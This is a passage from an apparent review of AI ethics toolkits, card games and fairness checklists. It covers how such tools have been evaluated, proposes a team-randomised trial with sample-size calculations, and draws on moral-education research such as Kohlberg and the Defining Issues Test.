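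In the handbook, bias comes up early, under data sources, and again later as its own topic. If the group gets stuck in an early argument about bias that goes beyond the data, the moderator should stop it and explain that the group will return to bias. Another instruction is to take gut feelings seriously, so colleagues have a reason to speak when they feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what, and the group has a reason to investigate.

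The drawback of covering ten topics in three hours is that each gets less than 18 minutes on average, since the opening summary and the closing discussion of values also take time. As in Prégent and Grinbaum's training, the discussion of values comes last, when people are most tired.

Franzke and colleagues argue that thoroughly documenting the discussion creates accountability. It does so only if someone outside the group reads the record and can demand an answer. DEDA has one link to such a process. If a session reveals a high privacy risk, European law requires a separate data protection assessment, which can include the session's notes. Utrecht University (2025) announced in June that it was developing a version of DEDA for media companies with the publisher DPG Media, for use from 2026.

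### Games that reward a good argument

In So and Kim's card game AI Ethics Dilemmas, players take on roles and debate scenarios about AI. According to Seo and colleagues, players compete to give the most persuasive ethical argument. Taking turns gives quiet people a chance to speak, but competing to persuade favours people who already speak well. The game is better suited to testing arguments about a known problem than to discovering a new one.

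Students have made similar games. Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, describe a course on ethics in language technology that began at the University of Groningen and has also run in Pavia and Turin. In 2024/25 the final project was to make something that would teach other people about the subject. Three groups independently chose card games and adapted the rules of existing ones:

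- *Quartet* usually has eight sets of four cards, on themes such as privacy and bias. Players ask one another for specific cards until they have complete sets.
- *Ethica ex Machina* is a fill-in-the-blank game for young adults. A prompt might be "My facial recognition software thinks I'm a ___", and the funniest answer wins.
- *Debatable* gives players a question or statement and a position to defend, which they may not agree with. The group then votes for the most convincing argument.

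*Quartet* teaches vocabulary more than reasoning, since a player can complete the privacy set without discussing privacy. Teenagers played it at a public science event in Groningen in September 2025. *Ethica ex Machina* depends on the conversation that follows the joke. *Debatable* is the most useful for practitioners, because players who must defend the other side have to find its best argument. Nissim and colleagues think its emphasis on rhetoric suits a subject with few definite truths, but many disputes about AI systems are partly factual. A salesperson could win a debate about the fall sensor by wrongly claiming that it stores nothing, and the vote would not expose the mistake. The game's information leaflet explains the themes, but players can't use it to check claims about a particular product.

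The course used these projects mainly to teach their makers. Preparing to explain a subject is often a good way to learn it, so the makers may well learn more than the players. Nissim and colleagues did not measure what players learned.

### Issues, rankings and decisions

The tools produce different results at the end of a session.

| | What comes up | What players rank | What remains afterwards |
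|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment Call | Problems seen from randomly drawn viewpoints | Nothing | Reviews and proposed solutions |
| Moral-IT | Risks, safeguards and obstacles | About five risks | A completed board |
| DEDA | Problems under ten topics, then values | No fixed ranking | Answers and action points |
| AI Ethics Dilemmas | Arguments about a scenario | Arguments | A winner |
| *Debatable* | Arguments for assigned positions | Arguments | A vote |
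| *Quartet* | Themes and terms | Nothing | A score |
| *Ethica ex Machina* | Jokes that may start a conversation | Answers, by how funny they are | A winner |

None of these decks, games and checklists forces players to rank values. The Moral-IT board comes closest, but a team that puts "location privacy" at the top has only said which risk worries it most, not whether privacy should prevail when a daughter wants to see her mother's movements.

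To make people rank values, a tool has to make them give something up. Prégent and Grinbaum did this by limiting groups to eight measures. Shen and colleagues linked each persona in *Value Cards* to particular models, so that choosing a model means disappointing someone. Another group of students on Nissim's course made a website called *Build Your Own Chatbot*, where users must choose between options for data, content filtering and debiasing on a limited budget. A budget like this would improve most of the card games.

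The tools' written results are also not the same as decisions. DEDA's action points come closest to commitments, but "find out who is missing from the data" commits the team only to investigating, not to acting on what it finds. For the fall sensor, a recorded decision might be: "We will delete the log every night from version 2. The daughter will lose her history, and we accept that because the carer never agreed to monitoring. Priya will make the change by 1 March." A team using any of the tools could add an entry like this in five minutes.

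### A fairness checklist made with practitioners

A team can return to a checklist throughout a project, not just use it in a single session. Few early AI ethics checklists seem to have been written with the practitioners who were supposed to use them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on a total of 37 products, services or consulting projects. Product managers and machine learning specialists were the largest groups.

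The researchers began with 14 interviews, showing participants a surgical checklist but not one for AI. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist from existing lists and research. They then revised it in two rounds of 90-minute workshops. Participants stuck notes next to items they wanted to change and used coloured dots to mark which items would be easy or difficult. In the second round they also reacted to storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly. The first round had 19 people in eight workshops and the second had 21 people in 19 workshops, so nearly all the second-round sessions had only one participant. The study is therefore better evidence of what individuals think of a checklist than of how a team talks when it uses one.

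#### What practitioners wanted

Work on fairness at these companies mostly depended on a few committed individuals. One engineer said someone would occasionally spot a problem and discuss it with colleagues. Another participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", because the process had no set stage for raising concerns. Participants wanted a formal process that would catch problems and protect the person who reported them. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone stop a release.

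Participants also wanted the checklist to fit their existing work, so the researchers organised it by stage of development instead of by ethical principle, and tied each stage to meetings that teams already hold. Participants expected to adapt the list to their products and asked for templates and examples. They thought that getting the views of affected people and checking fairness after launch would be particularly hard. The researchers kept both tasks on the list, hoping that this would push companies to change.

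#### What they feared

Some participants feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of following a procedure. One recalled that people had ticked off a security checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Others thought that teams would game any item with a number in it, or that engineers would look only for technical fixes.

One participant, a manager, suggested showing a vice-president a red, yellow or green rating for each product manager every quarter, because companies give resources to what they measure. Another participant objected that product managers already have incentives to look as if they have done the right thing. A green rating could therefore mean either that a manager's products are fair or that the manager has learned how to get a green rating.

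#### What the finished checklist contains

Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages: Envision, Define, Prototype, Build, Launch and Evolve. Its introduction states that completing it will not guarantee fairness. At the start, teams consider whether the system should exist at all and whether any stakeholder group would prefer that it didn't. Most of the tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' review neglect the decision about whether a system should exist.

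Most stages end with similar instructions. If the team finds a possible harm, it should revise the system. If it can't, it should document why, plan what to do instead and "consider aborting development", a phrase that appears 12 times. A team can follow that last instruction by briefly considering the idea and then continuing, but the written explanation takes more effort and gives others something to challenge.

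The order of the items also helps, because teams decide during Define how much deviation from their fairness criteria they will accept, before they test the system during Prototype. If the team in the recidivism example had set a maximum gap of 7 percentage points in false positive rates, it would have had to reject Model 3, which has a gap of 9.4 points, or explain in writing why it was changing the limit. A team that set the limit after seeing the results could choose 10 points and keep Model 3. The researchers let each team choose its own number, partly because of fears that teams would game a prescribed one.

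### The UK Statistics Authority's shorter list

The UK Statistics Authority's *High-level ethics checklist for machine learning* has 11 short headings, beginning with "THINK". Six cover general principles, such as public good and legal compliance, and four cover machine learning. The checklist is for people doing statistical work, who can finish it in one sitting and contact the authority's data ethics team if they need help.

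Many of its questions are about whether the reader has considered an issue such as "the potential for bias". A team could truthfully answer yes and launch either Model 3 or Model 4. Other questions demand more. A team might have to answer no when asked whether machine learning is the most suitable method, and someone could test the team's answer on whether a different researcher could reproduce the results. The authority also wants analysts to document any bias they find and to establish a chain of human responsibility.

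Unlike the fairness checklist, this one doesn't link its questions to particular meetings or include an instruction to set a limit in advance. It is a good reminder for a careful analyst but would do little to restrain a team in a hurry. Replacing "Have you considered bias?" with "Which groups did you compare, and what did you find?" would make it much stronger without making it longer.

### Do checklists only invite box-ticking?

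Evidence from aviation supports the case against checklists. Madaio and colleagues describe how airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or combined several, and so missed critical actions. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers found problems with both the lists and how airlines adopted them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. If trained pilots can misuse a list of fairly simple actions, software teams can also misuse one about fairness, where people often disagree about the right action.

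Ticking off a checklist may even do harm, because it gives a manager who ignored fairness a completed form to show as evidence of having considered it. Prégent and Grinbaum tried to avoid this risk by leaving their own checklist incomplete.

A checklist can give an individual a formal reason to raise a concern. Instead of interrupting the lead engineer with a vague worry about the log, the fall-sensor tester could point out that the team had to document its data before the next review and had not done so. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which surgical checklists made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen. One of their own participants said that once there was a checklist for accessibility, meaning whether disabled people can use a product, "it didn't matter if it was one person" asking for a review.

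Both arguments depend on the checklist being official. The tester can insist on it only if managers require it, and only then do her colleagues have a reason to fake it. The participant who praised the accessibility checklist also said that for a while teams did not block releases over accessibility, but now they do. That suggests the list worked because managers came to enforce it, which is a reason to get their support when introducing one and to expect little from the document alone.

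Surgery may also be a misleading comparison, since many surgical checks have a clear right answer. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer one. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

Adapting a checklist to a product can reduce box-ticking, because people take relevant questions more seriously. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* warns that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail a team needs. But whoever adapts the list can also remove the awkward questions. Participants in the 2020 study expected product managers to do the adapting, though one of their colleagues worried about product managers' incentives. A company could let product managers add items freely but require someone outside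 the team to approve any deletion.

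## What would show that a toolkit works, and how have toolkits been tested?

Suppose the fall-sensor company wants to know whether Judgment Call works before its engineers spend an hour on it. "Works" could mean three things.

Usability is ease of use, which the company could test by giving a team the cards and watching whether the players understand the ratings and finish on time. Efficacy is whether a tool can produce the intended result under ideal conditions, which for this game would mean a skilled facilitator, willing players and no deadline. Researchers could check whether people who have played spot more problems in a new product than similar people who haven't. Effectiveness is whether the tool produces the result where people normally use it. To test that, busy teams would run the game themselves, and researchers would check whether they changed the sensor, for example by having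 it delete the log every night.

A tool that fails under ideal conditions (an efficacy trial) is unlikely to succeed under ordinary ones (an effectiveness trial), but success under ideal conditions doesn't guarantee success under ordinary ones. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* traces these definitions to a 1986 paper on health promotion by Brian Flay and points out that if an effectiveness trial finds no effect and nobody has tested efficacy, the result is ambiguous. If a company tries a discussion game and finds no effect, for example, the game may be useless, in which case the company should drop it, or teams may have skipped half of it to save time, in which case the company should set aside enough time for it.

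*Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) explains why effects tend to shrink outside ideal conditions. Efficacy studies often select motivated people and supervise them closely, while ordinary workplaces have less time, training and support. People may also behave differently because they know someone is studying them. Study conditions range from ideal to ordinary, and medical researchers use the PRECIS-2 framework to rate a trial on nine features, such as how it recruits people and how closely it follows them up.

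By those criteria, Seo and colleagues' test of their digital Judgment Call was much closer to an efficacy study. They paid 45 students to discuss a fictional smart lens in a university classroom, with a trained facilitator present. The students in each group were strangers, so none faced the fall-sensor tester's difficulty of having to contradict a boss.

### How developers have tested their tools

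Berman and colleagues searched for responsible AI tools in late 2022 and found 243. They excluded 98:

- 35 low-level formulas or algorithms that practitioners could not use directly
- 35 organisations, information services and concepts that were not really tools
- 17 sets of high-level principles
- 7 tools that were obsolete, missing or available only under a commercial licence
- 4 tools unrelated to responsible AI

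From the remaining 145 they chose 27 for variety and analysed 37 publications about them. Judgment Call, *Value Cards*, Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas were all in the sample. A publication can appear in more than one row of this table:

| Type of evaluation | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey following another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
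| Think-aloud interview | 3 |
| Stand-alone survey | 3 |
| Developers' own experience of the tool | 3 |
| Interview of unspecified type | 2 |
| Focus group | 2 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) | 2 |

The table includes only 28 of the 37 publications. Thirteen of those appear only under worked examples, case studies or the developers' own experience, which a developer can write up without testing the tool on anyone else. The table has no row for randomised trials.

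Most evaluations were small, qualitative studies of usability. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. One was the original paper on Judgment Call, which attributed the game's impact on society to its effectiveness in helping people explore ethical questions. The evidence came from workshops and a follow-up survey at the company where the game's designers worked. This evidence can show that colleagues found the game useful, but not that it affected society.

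The evaluations also tended to study one person using a tool alone, although teams build most AI systems. In one study, researchers told participants that they were their team's decision-maker and gave them a notebook of analysis by an imaginary colleague. This setup couldn't show what happens when real colleagues disagree or refuse to fund a change.

Many developers judged a tool by how well it fitted existing work, for instance by whether people could use it without reading the documentation. Berman and colleagues see a conflict between this standard and the usual reason for making such a tool, which is that existing ways of working are inadequate. Judgment Call would be quicker to play and might well get better usability ratings if teams skipped the stakeholders who can't use the product, but teams would then miss some of the people they most easily forget.

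Several publications called their tests "realistic" or "real world" even though the participants were students or the researchers' contacts, or the data came from a public set such as COMPAS. The label obscures the differences from real workplaces that matter most to whether a toolkit works, such as deadlines and managers.

Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so its proportions don't describe all tools, and companies may have run evaluations that they never published. Kuehnert and colleagues found a similar shortage in a later, larger review. Only about a third of the tools showed signs of validation, even though a test of the code was enough to count. They cite Judgment Call as an example of a real-world pilot, which makes it one of the better-tested tools. They looked only at each tool's own documentation, reasoning that a busy company is unlikely to look further. Their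 count therefore leaves out later tests by other people, such as a 2022 study in which researchers watched practitioners try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360.

A more recent test also relied on users' opinions. In the first phase of *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, 30 designers watched two videos, one about a library of AI capabilities and one about the value and harm cards, then rated both parts and the whole toolkit. The researchers avoided drawing causal conclusions from the ratings.

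### Lessons from education research

Berman and colleagues want developers to begin with a theory of change, which is a chain of if-then statements about how using a tool leads to the intended result. For Judgment Call, the chain might be:

1. If players write reviews as other people, they will notice harms they had missed.
2. If they notice a harm, they will propose a change.
3. If they propose a change, someone with authority will approve it.
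4. If someone approves it, the team will build it and fewer people will be harmed.

Researchers can test each link separately. If the third link is usually the one that fails, better cards won't help, and the company should invite a manager to the game.

Education researchers run controlled trials of new curricula, even though schools vary as much as companies do and pupils change classes in the middle of a study. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews these trials against published standards, so that head teachers don't have to judge the statistics. Berman and colleagues suggest that responsible AI needs something similar. They also suggest studying whole teams at several companies, registering hypotheses before collecting data, and involving the people a system affects in deciding what counts as success. Few developers could afford all this, so Berman and colleagues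 look to governments and research consortia for support.

They also pass on a warning from education that a test of learning can end up measuring how good pupils are at taking tests. Software may change during a trial, so researchers would have to keep to one version, which is easier with a printed deck.

### How a weak toolkit can look effective

After the digital Judgment Call session, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity much higher than before, with effect sizes of 1.43 for noticing issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. An effect size above 0.8 usually counts as large. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result, and their study illustrates most of the ways a test can make a toolkit look better than it is.

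The study had no comparison group, so the gains could have come from the novelty of the session or from any long conversation about ethics. The researchers explain that a fair comparison was hard to design because removing the three AI participants would have halved each group, and replacing them with people would have raised the question of how talkative the AI participants should be. These problems do make it hard to isolate what the AI participants contribute. As a simpler check, the researchers could have had half the students, chosen at random, fill in the questionnaire twice before their session. Any rise in scores between those two questionnaires could not have come from the game. Control groups are often missing in more established fields too. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, a systematic review, fewer than half of the studies had one.

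Volunteers are another problem, because people who sign up to discuss ethics may already care about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who set out to improve one organisation's templates and checklists. After sitting in on its meetings, they concluded that the more pressing problem was practitioners who resisted such work or felt it had little to do with them. A trial should therefore recruit whole teams, including sceptics, and average the results of every team assigned to the game, even those that cancel the session. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* distinguishes efficacy, which concerns the people who receive an intervention, from effectiveness, which concerns everyone who is offered it.

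The students also rated themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". A persuasive session can raise these ratings by making students more confident, even if their ability hasn't improved. Students whose ability has improved may also rate themselves lower because they now realize how much they used to miss. It would be better to give people a case and count the consequences they find.

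The test case should differ from the training. The game has players list people whom a product excludes, and one statement in the questionnaire was about designs that disadvantage certain groups, so students could easily tell which answer the researchers hoped for. *Outcome of a research ethics training workshop among clinicians and scientists*, a study at a Nigerian university, acknowledges that some of its questions may have tested memory of facts rather than reasoning through a dilemma. A team that has practised on a fall sensor could be tested on a hiring tool, using a case written by someone who has never seen the cards.

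Even honest developers can get biased results when they test their own tool, because they choose the questions and participants may want to please them. An independent group should run the trial and publish its plan in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop a measure that shows no improvement.

Seo and colleagues measured the gains straight after the discussion. Only a second test some months later could show whether they lasted.

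### A trial that would answer the question

Independent researchers could recruit product teams of about five people from several companies and randomly assign each team to one of three groups. The first would play Judgment Call. The second would discuss the ethics of its product for the same amount of time, without cards or rules. The third would do neither until the trial was over. If the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third, companies would only need to set aside time for discussion.

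A week later, and again after six months, everyone would work alone to write responses to new cases. An assistant would remove phrases that could reveal the writer's group, such as "one-star review", and two raters would then score each answer without knowing which group it came from. The researchers would also ask every team at the start which changes it already planned. Six months later, someone who didn't know which group each team was in would read the design documents and record any further changes and the reasons given for them.

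To estimate how many people this needs, let d be the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A medium effect is usually a d of 0.5, which means that the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number of people per group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

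For a d of 0.5 this gives 63, and a more exact calculation gives 64.

That assumes people are assigned one by one. Teammates influence each other, so five of them provide less information than five strangers. The correction is to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of five and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4.

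| What the trial measures | Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, people assigned singly | d = 0.5 | 64 people |
| Reasoning, teams assigned | d = 0.5 | 90 people in 18 teams |
| Reasoning, teams assigned | d = 0.25 | 355 people in 71 teams |
| Whether the team changed its product | 50% of teams instead of 30% | 93 teams |

The second row gives a total of 54 teams and 270 people across the three groups, before allowing for dropouts. The value of ρ is a guess, and a value of 0.2 would raise the number of teams per group from 18 to 24. Seo and colleagues had 15 teams in all, and their main test treated the 45 students as if they had taken part separately.

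The last two rows are less encouraging. The game's advantage over an ordinary discussion is probably smaller than its advantage over nothing, so a trial with 54 teams could easily fail to detect it. Because each team makes only one set of design decisions, a trial would need about 280 teams to detect even a quite large effect of the game on products. It would make sense to run the smaller trial first and pay for the larger one only if people's reasoning improved.

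### Can anyone measure better ethical reasoning?

A sceptic could object that the raters have no shared standard for scoring. Researchers don't agree on what it means to reason better about privacy and safety, as they do on what it means to read better. Berman and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed measures and that people dispute even how to define fairness. If raters give higher scores to conclusions they share, the trial will measure agreement with the raters rather than the quality of the reasoning.

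But they can score a good deal without deciding who is right. On a case about the fall sensor, they could check whether a participant:

- identifies the carer and the resident as well as the daughter who bought the sensor
- describes correctly what the sensor records
- states the best argument for the option they reject, well enough that its supporters would accept the description
- says which missing fact would change their mind
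- reaches the same conclusion when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the carer's nationality

Two people could do well on all five measures and still disagree about deleting the log. Each measure has weaknesses. Counting stakeholders rewards long lists, and a fluent writer may get credit for an argument that a quieter colleague understands better. Raters should also score some answers independently, because a measure is of little use if they rarely agree on it.

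Hospitals have a similar problem with clinical ethics committees, which advise staff on difficult cases. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a systematic review, recommends studying whether the advice affects clinical decisions and asking staff and patients whether it improved care. It also recommends collecting data over a long period, since a committee may hear few cases in a year. The fall-sensor company could likewise ask residents and carers about a change without telling them it came from a game.

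Recording that a product changed doesn't show that it improved. A team might delete the log and lose the evidence that a resident had been falling more often. But nearly everyone would agree that some changes are improvements, such as comparing a model's errors across groups for the first time or giving people a way to contest a decision. A trial could count those separately and publish the disputed changes with the team's reasons, so that readers can judge them.

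## Do people reason differently after discussing dilemmas?

Psychologists began testing this in American classrooms in the late 1960s, decades before anyone made ethics cards for engineers. They could score moral reasoning because they had a theory of what makes it better, and some of their studies had comparison groups.

### Dilemma discussions in schools

The theory came from Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist who worried about how schools taught values. His young son once told him he didn't want to be one of the "bad boys", who didn't put their books back and got yelled at. The boy's teacher had unknowingly taught a rule about tidiness as a moral one. Kohlberg wanted teachers to improve children's moral reasoning without telling them what to conclude.

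Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops in six stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. At the lowest stages, people ask what Heinz stands to gain or lose. Later they ask what a good husband would do or what the law requires, and at the highest stages they ask what a just law would protect. The stage depends on the reasons a person gives, so two people at the same stage can disagree about the theft.

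Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's students, discussed dilemmas with a small class of 11- and 12-year-olds for 12 weeks. The pupils argued with one another, and Blatt supported arguments one stage above those most of them used. By the end, nearly two thirds had moved up a stage. In a larger study that Blatt and Kohlberg published in 1975, the gains were smaller but still visible a year later.

*Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) tested whether ordinary teachers could get the same result. Pupils' reasoning advanced substantially in some classrooms but not others, and classes that held more discussions were more likely to improve. A company that gives its managers a card deck should expect results to vary at least as much.

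The strongest recent evidence also comes from children. In *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions*, Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the classes of 704 Swiss primary school children, aged about ten, to either a discussion programme or their usual language lessons. Over a school year, those in the programme read four books about children who exclude others and discussed them in small groups. Their teachers had learned to let the children run the discussions and to prompt them for reasons.

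At the beginning, middle and end of the year, every child discussed and wrote about a story in which loyalty to friends conflicts with fairness. The discussion groups came to make about half as many unsupported claims as the other classes. In their own writing, these children gave 67% more moral justifications and were more likely to address both sides of the conflict, for example by writing that leaving a girl out is unfair but that they could lose their friends by inviting her.

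This is good evidence that a year of practice in arguing improves children's arguments about similar conflicts. But the programme combined books, teacher training and discussion, so the trial can't separate their effects. Gasser and colleagues also counted an increase in moral justifications as progress because loyalty in these stories meant sacrificing important moral concerns. A case such as the fall sensor's movement log, where both sides have good moral reasons, would need different scoring.

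### The Defining Issues Test

Scoring Kohlberg's interviews took trained people a long time. In the 1970s, James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test, a quicker, multiple-choice alternative. People read a dilemma, rate 12 considerations and rank the four most important. Their first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The main score is the percentage of points given to "postconventional" considerations, which appeal to ideals that people can share and question. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma.

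*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies that used the test. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas had a modest effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, while courses in social studies and the humanities had an effect of less than 0.1. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.4 is a rise of six points.

Adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people, which is encouraging for tools aimed at practitioners. But programmes lasting about three to twelve weeks worked best, and most of the toolkits provide only a single session of one to four hours.

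#### What does a higher score mean?

*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) replaced Kohlberg's six stages with three ways of thinking: personal interest, maintaining norms and postconventional. People mix all three, and development means relying more on the last. Rest and colleagues still considered this shift an improvement, which critics dispute.

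Part of the dispute is political. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest scores in early studies, and Rest used them to set the top of the scale. These experts also tended to choose the same actions. The centre now counts how often a test-taker's choices match theirs, as a proxy for a "humanitarian liberal perspective". A course could therefore raise scores partly by moving students towards the views of philosophy professors.

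People can also recognise a good argument without being able to think of one. Rest and colleagues considered this a strength of the test, because Kohlberg's interviews gave people credit only for what they could put into words. They cited research showing that people are poor at explaining their own thinking. But a tester who wants to challenge a lead engineer has to produce the argument herself.

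The test's emphasis on principles can also be misleading. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its 11 members could agree on particular cases but not on the principles behind their judgements. Members of a product team might likewise agree, for different reasons, to delete a log every night, yet get quite different scores on the test.

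The test also fits ethics toolkits poorly. Its top scores go to reasoning about how a whole society should cooperate, which Rest and colleagues distinguish from how people treat one another face to face. They class working out what each stakeholder gains and loses, without considering society's rules and institutions, as personal-interest thinking, the least advanced type. But listing those gains and losses is much of what people practise in Judgment Call, so players could get better at spotting harm to a carer or a resident without raising their score.

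### Value Cards in a university course

Shen and colleagues tested *Value Cards* in September 2020 in a course on human-AI interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, which met on Zoom. Of the 62 students who took part, 56 allowed the researchers to use their data. The exercise had five steps:

1. Students took a quiz on error rates, using recidivism prediction as the example. They had already had a lecture on the definitions.
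2. They read the model cards and each chose a model.
3. They discussed the models in 14 groups of about four, and each group wrote a recommendation to policymakers.
4. They completed a survey and discussed the exercise as a class.
5. A week later they took a second quiz, this time about loan applications.

Every group had the eight model cards. Three groups had nothing else, three also had checklist cards, four had persona cards, and four had both. The first checklist card is about competing values, and the second has questions about who might be affected. Students use the third to rate the type, degree, scale and direction of each effect.

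The models were:

| Model | Correct predictions | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Gap between groups | Reoffenders missed | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 8.0% | 6.1 points | 74.6% | 14.9 points |
| 2 | 60.0% | 45.5% | 7.4 points | 29.8% | 9.2 points |
| 3 | 70.4% | 10.1% | 9.4 points | 65.2% | 20.6 points |
| 4 | 64.1% | 31.9% | 6.7 points | 42.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5 | 66.7% | 1.9% | 2.6 points | 90.5% | 9.8 points |
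| 6 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 18.9 points | 35.6% | 23.2 points |
| 7 | 69.1% | 4.7% | 6.9 points | 78.7% | 15.1 points |
| 8 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 19.4 points | 18.0% | 14.6 points |

The judge would want Model 3, which is the most accurate. The defendant would want Model 5, which rarely flags anyone but misses nine in ten reoffenders. The community member would want Model 8, which misses the fewest reoffenders but flags more than half of the people who would not reoffend. The fairness advocate would want Model 5 or Model 2, depending on which gap they think matters more.

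The gaps are again one group's rate minus the other's. The cards also give gaps for accuracy, and 20 of the 24 printed gaps follow this definition. The most serious of the four exceptions is on Model 3's card, which gives a gap of 9 points for missed reoffenders. That makes it the smallest gap of any model on this measure, when by the definition it should be the second largest. If the students had the card shown in the published paper, some may have believed that Model 3, the most accurate model, was also the fairest on this measure.

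#### What the students learned

The average quiz score rose from 0.68 to 0.84 among the 53 students who took both quizzes. This is a large gain, about one standard deviation, and it was still there after a week. One student said during the discussion, "now I understand everything way better."

But the researchers can't attribute this gain to the cards, because they had no comparison group that studied error rates for the same length of time without them. The students had also taken a similar quiz before and were in the early weeks of a course on the subject. The second quiz used a different task, which may have been easier. The study does show that students can do well on such a quiz a week after using the cards.

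The researchers also asked students which metrics matter most when tuning an algorithm. They chose 2.3 on average before the exercise and 2.8 just after it. Shen and colleagues think this shows that students had recognised more of the values at stake. Considering more metrics is progress for someone who had looked only at accuracy, and one student wrote that they no longer believed accuracy alone could rank models. But choosing more metrics can also be a way to avoid a decision. Another student concluded that all of them should be "equally prioritized", although none of the eight models does well on every metric.

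Ten of the 14 groups agreed on a model. One of them gave a lot of weight to wrongful flags, reasoning that people are innocent until proven guilty. A group that failed to agree wrote that, without more context, it had no objective basis for deciding whether wrongful flags or missed reoffenders were worse. Both arguments are reasonable, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of how well the groups reasoned.

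Discussion can also leave a factual mistake uncorrected. One student asked whether the bias might come from the data, apparently believing that 70% of the defendants were White and 30% were African American. The researchers had included equal numbers of each. Shen and colleagues count the question as a sign of deeper thinking, and it may well be, but a team that acted on it would waste time correcting an imbalance that did not exist.

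#### Did the extra cards help?

When the researchers adjusted for first-quiz scores, students with persona cards did slightly better on the second quiz (p = 0.07). The cards did not significantly change how many metrics students chose.

The survey asked students how well they understood the judge, the defendant, the community member and the fairness advocate:

| Cards | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
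| Models only | 5.8 |
| Models and checklists | 5.0 |
| Models and personas | 5.7 |
| All three | 6.3 |

Adding checklists alone seems to have lowered the students' ratings (p = 0.04), perhaps because they spent their time on the checklist instead of the people. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three groups had that combination and members of a group influence each other. If a tenth of the variation in ratings lay between groups, the p-value would be roughly 0.07. Another limitation is that the students were rating their own understanding.

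Groups with both persona and checklist cards mostly ignored the checklists. Three of the four never mentioned them, and one student complained that everyone was too busy arguing for their personas. Groups with only checklists used them more. One worked through them in order and listed guards, taxpayers and politicians among the people affected.

Persona cards helped some students imagine a defendant's fear of a wrongful flag, but others found the characters too simple or could not put themselves in their position. Several said having a persona made them more stubborn. One reported, "Persona Card made me defensive. I'm fighting for my persona." The researchers suggest students could write their own personas or read about the characters in a story. Students could also swap personas halfway through, so that each has to defend a position they have just attacked.

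### Discussing ethics with language models

In the digital Judgment Call that Seo and colleagues described in September 2026, each group had three students and three language-model agents, and another agent moderated. All the agents used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times, so a newer model might behave differently.

Each agent had a name, a university subject and an ethical outlook. Yeon-Su Song, a social welfare student, spoke up for people others might overlook. Hoon Park studied philosophy and stressed duties and worst cases. Mu-Young Lim, an engineer, looked for practical solutions. The moderator invited people to raise their hands, chose the speaking order at random, kept time and summarised the ideas.

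In one group, a student listed a "data manager" as a stakeholder without much thought. When an agent asked what he meant, he explained that such a person could misuse private information. Another student had thought the point too obvious to ask about and would have missed this concern without the agent's question.

#### How large is an effect of 1.43?

The gains in the students' self-ratings (d = 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences) are the average rise divided by a standard deviation, but researchers can use either of two. One is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much students differ from each other. The other is the standard deviation of the rises, which measures how much students differ in their improvement. If scores vary equally before and after, the two are related by:

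SD of rises = SD of scores × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the first and second scores. With an r of 0.7, the standard deviation of the rises is only 77% of that of the scores. A d of 1.43 based on the rises would then be about 1.1 based on the scores.

Either figure is far above the 0.4 or so for dilemma discussion programmes, even though many of those lasted for weeks and this session took about an hour. A plausible explanation is that it is much easier to change what people say about their own awareness than how they score on a test of judgement. The game is unlikely to be three times as effective as those programmes.

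Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the game. If similar students had discussed the smart lens for an hour without the game and their ratings had risen by 1.0 standard deviation, the game would account for only the remaining 0.43.

The agents' contribution is even less certain. Students thought they gained the most awareness from listing stakeholders and writing reviews, which are both part of the original card game. One engineering student said they usually went straight to the problem and solution, and that starting with stakeholders felt new.

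#### Agents that agreed too readily

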